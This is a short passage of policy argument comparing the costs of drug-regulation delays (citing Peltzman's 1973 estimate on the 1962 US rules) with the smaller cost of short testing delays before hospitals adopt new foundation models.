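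Drug regulation shows how much people can lose when regulators require more testing. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter American rules of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. However, the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the rules may not explain the whole drop.

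The comparison with drugs also leaves out the race among firms to release new models. When a drug arrives a year late, patients lose a year of treatment. Foundation models come out every few months, so a patient whose hospital waits eight weeks for a new one can use the previous model in the meantime. A short delay therefore deprives the patient only of the new model's improvements, which are usually worth much less than having a model at all.
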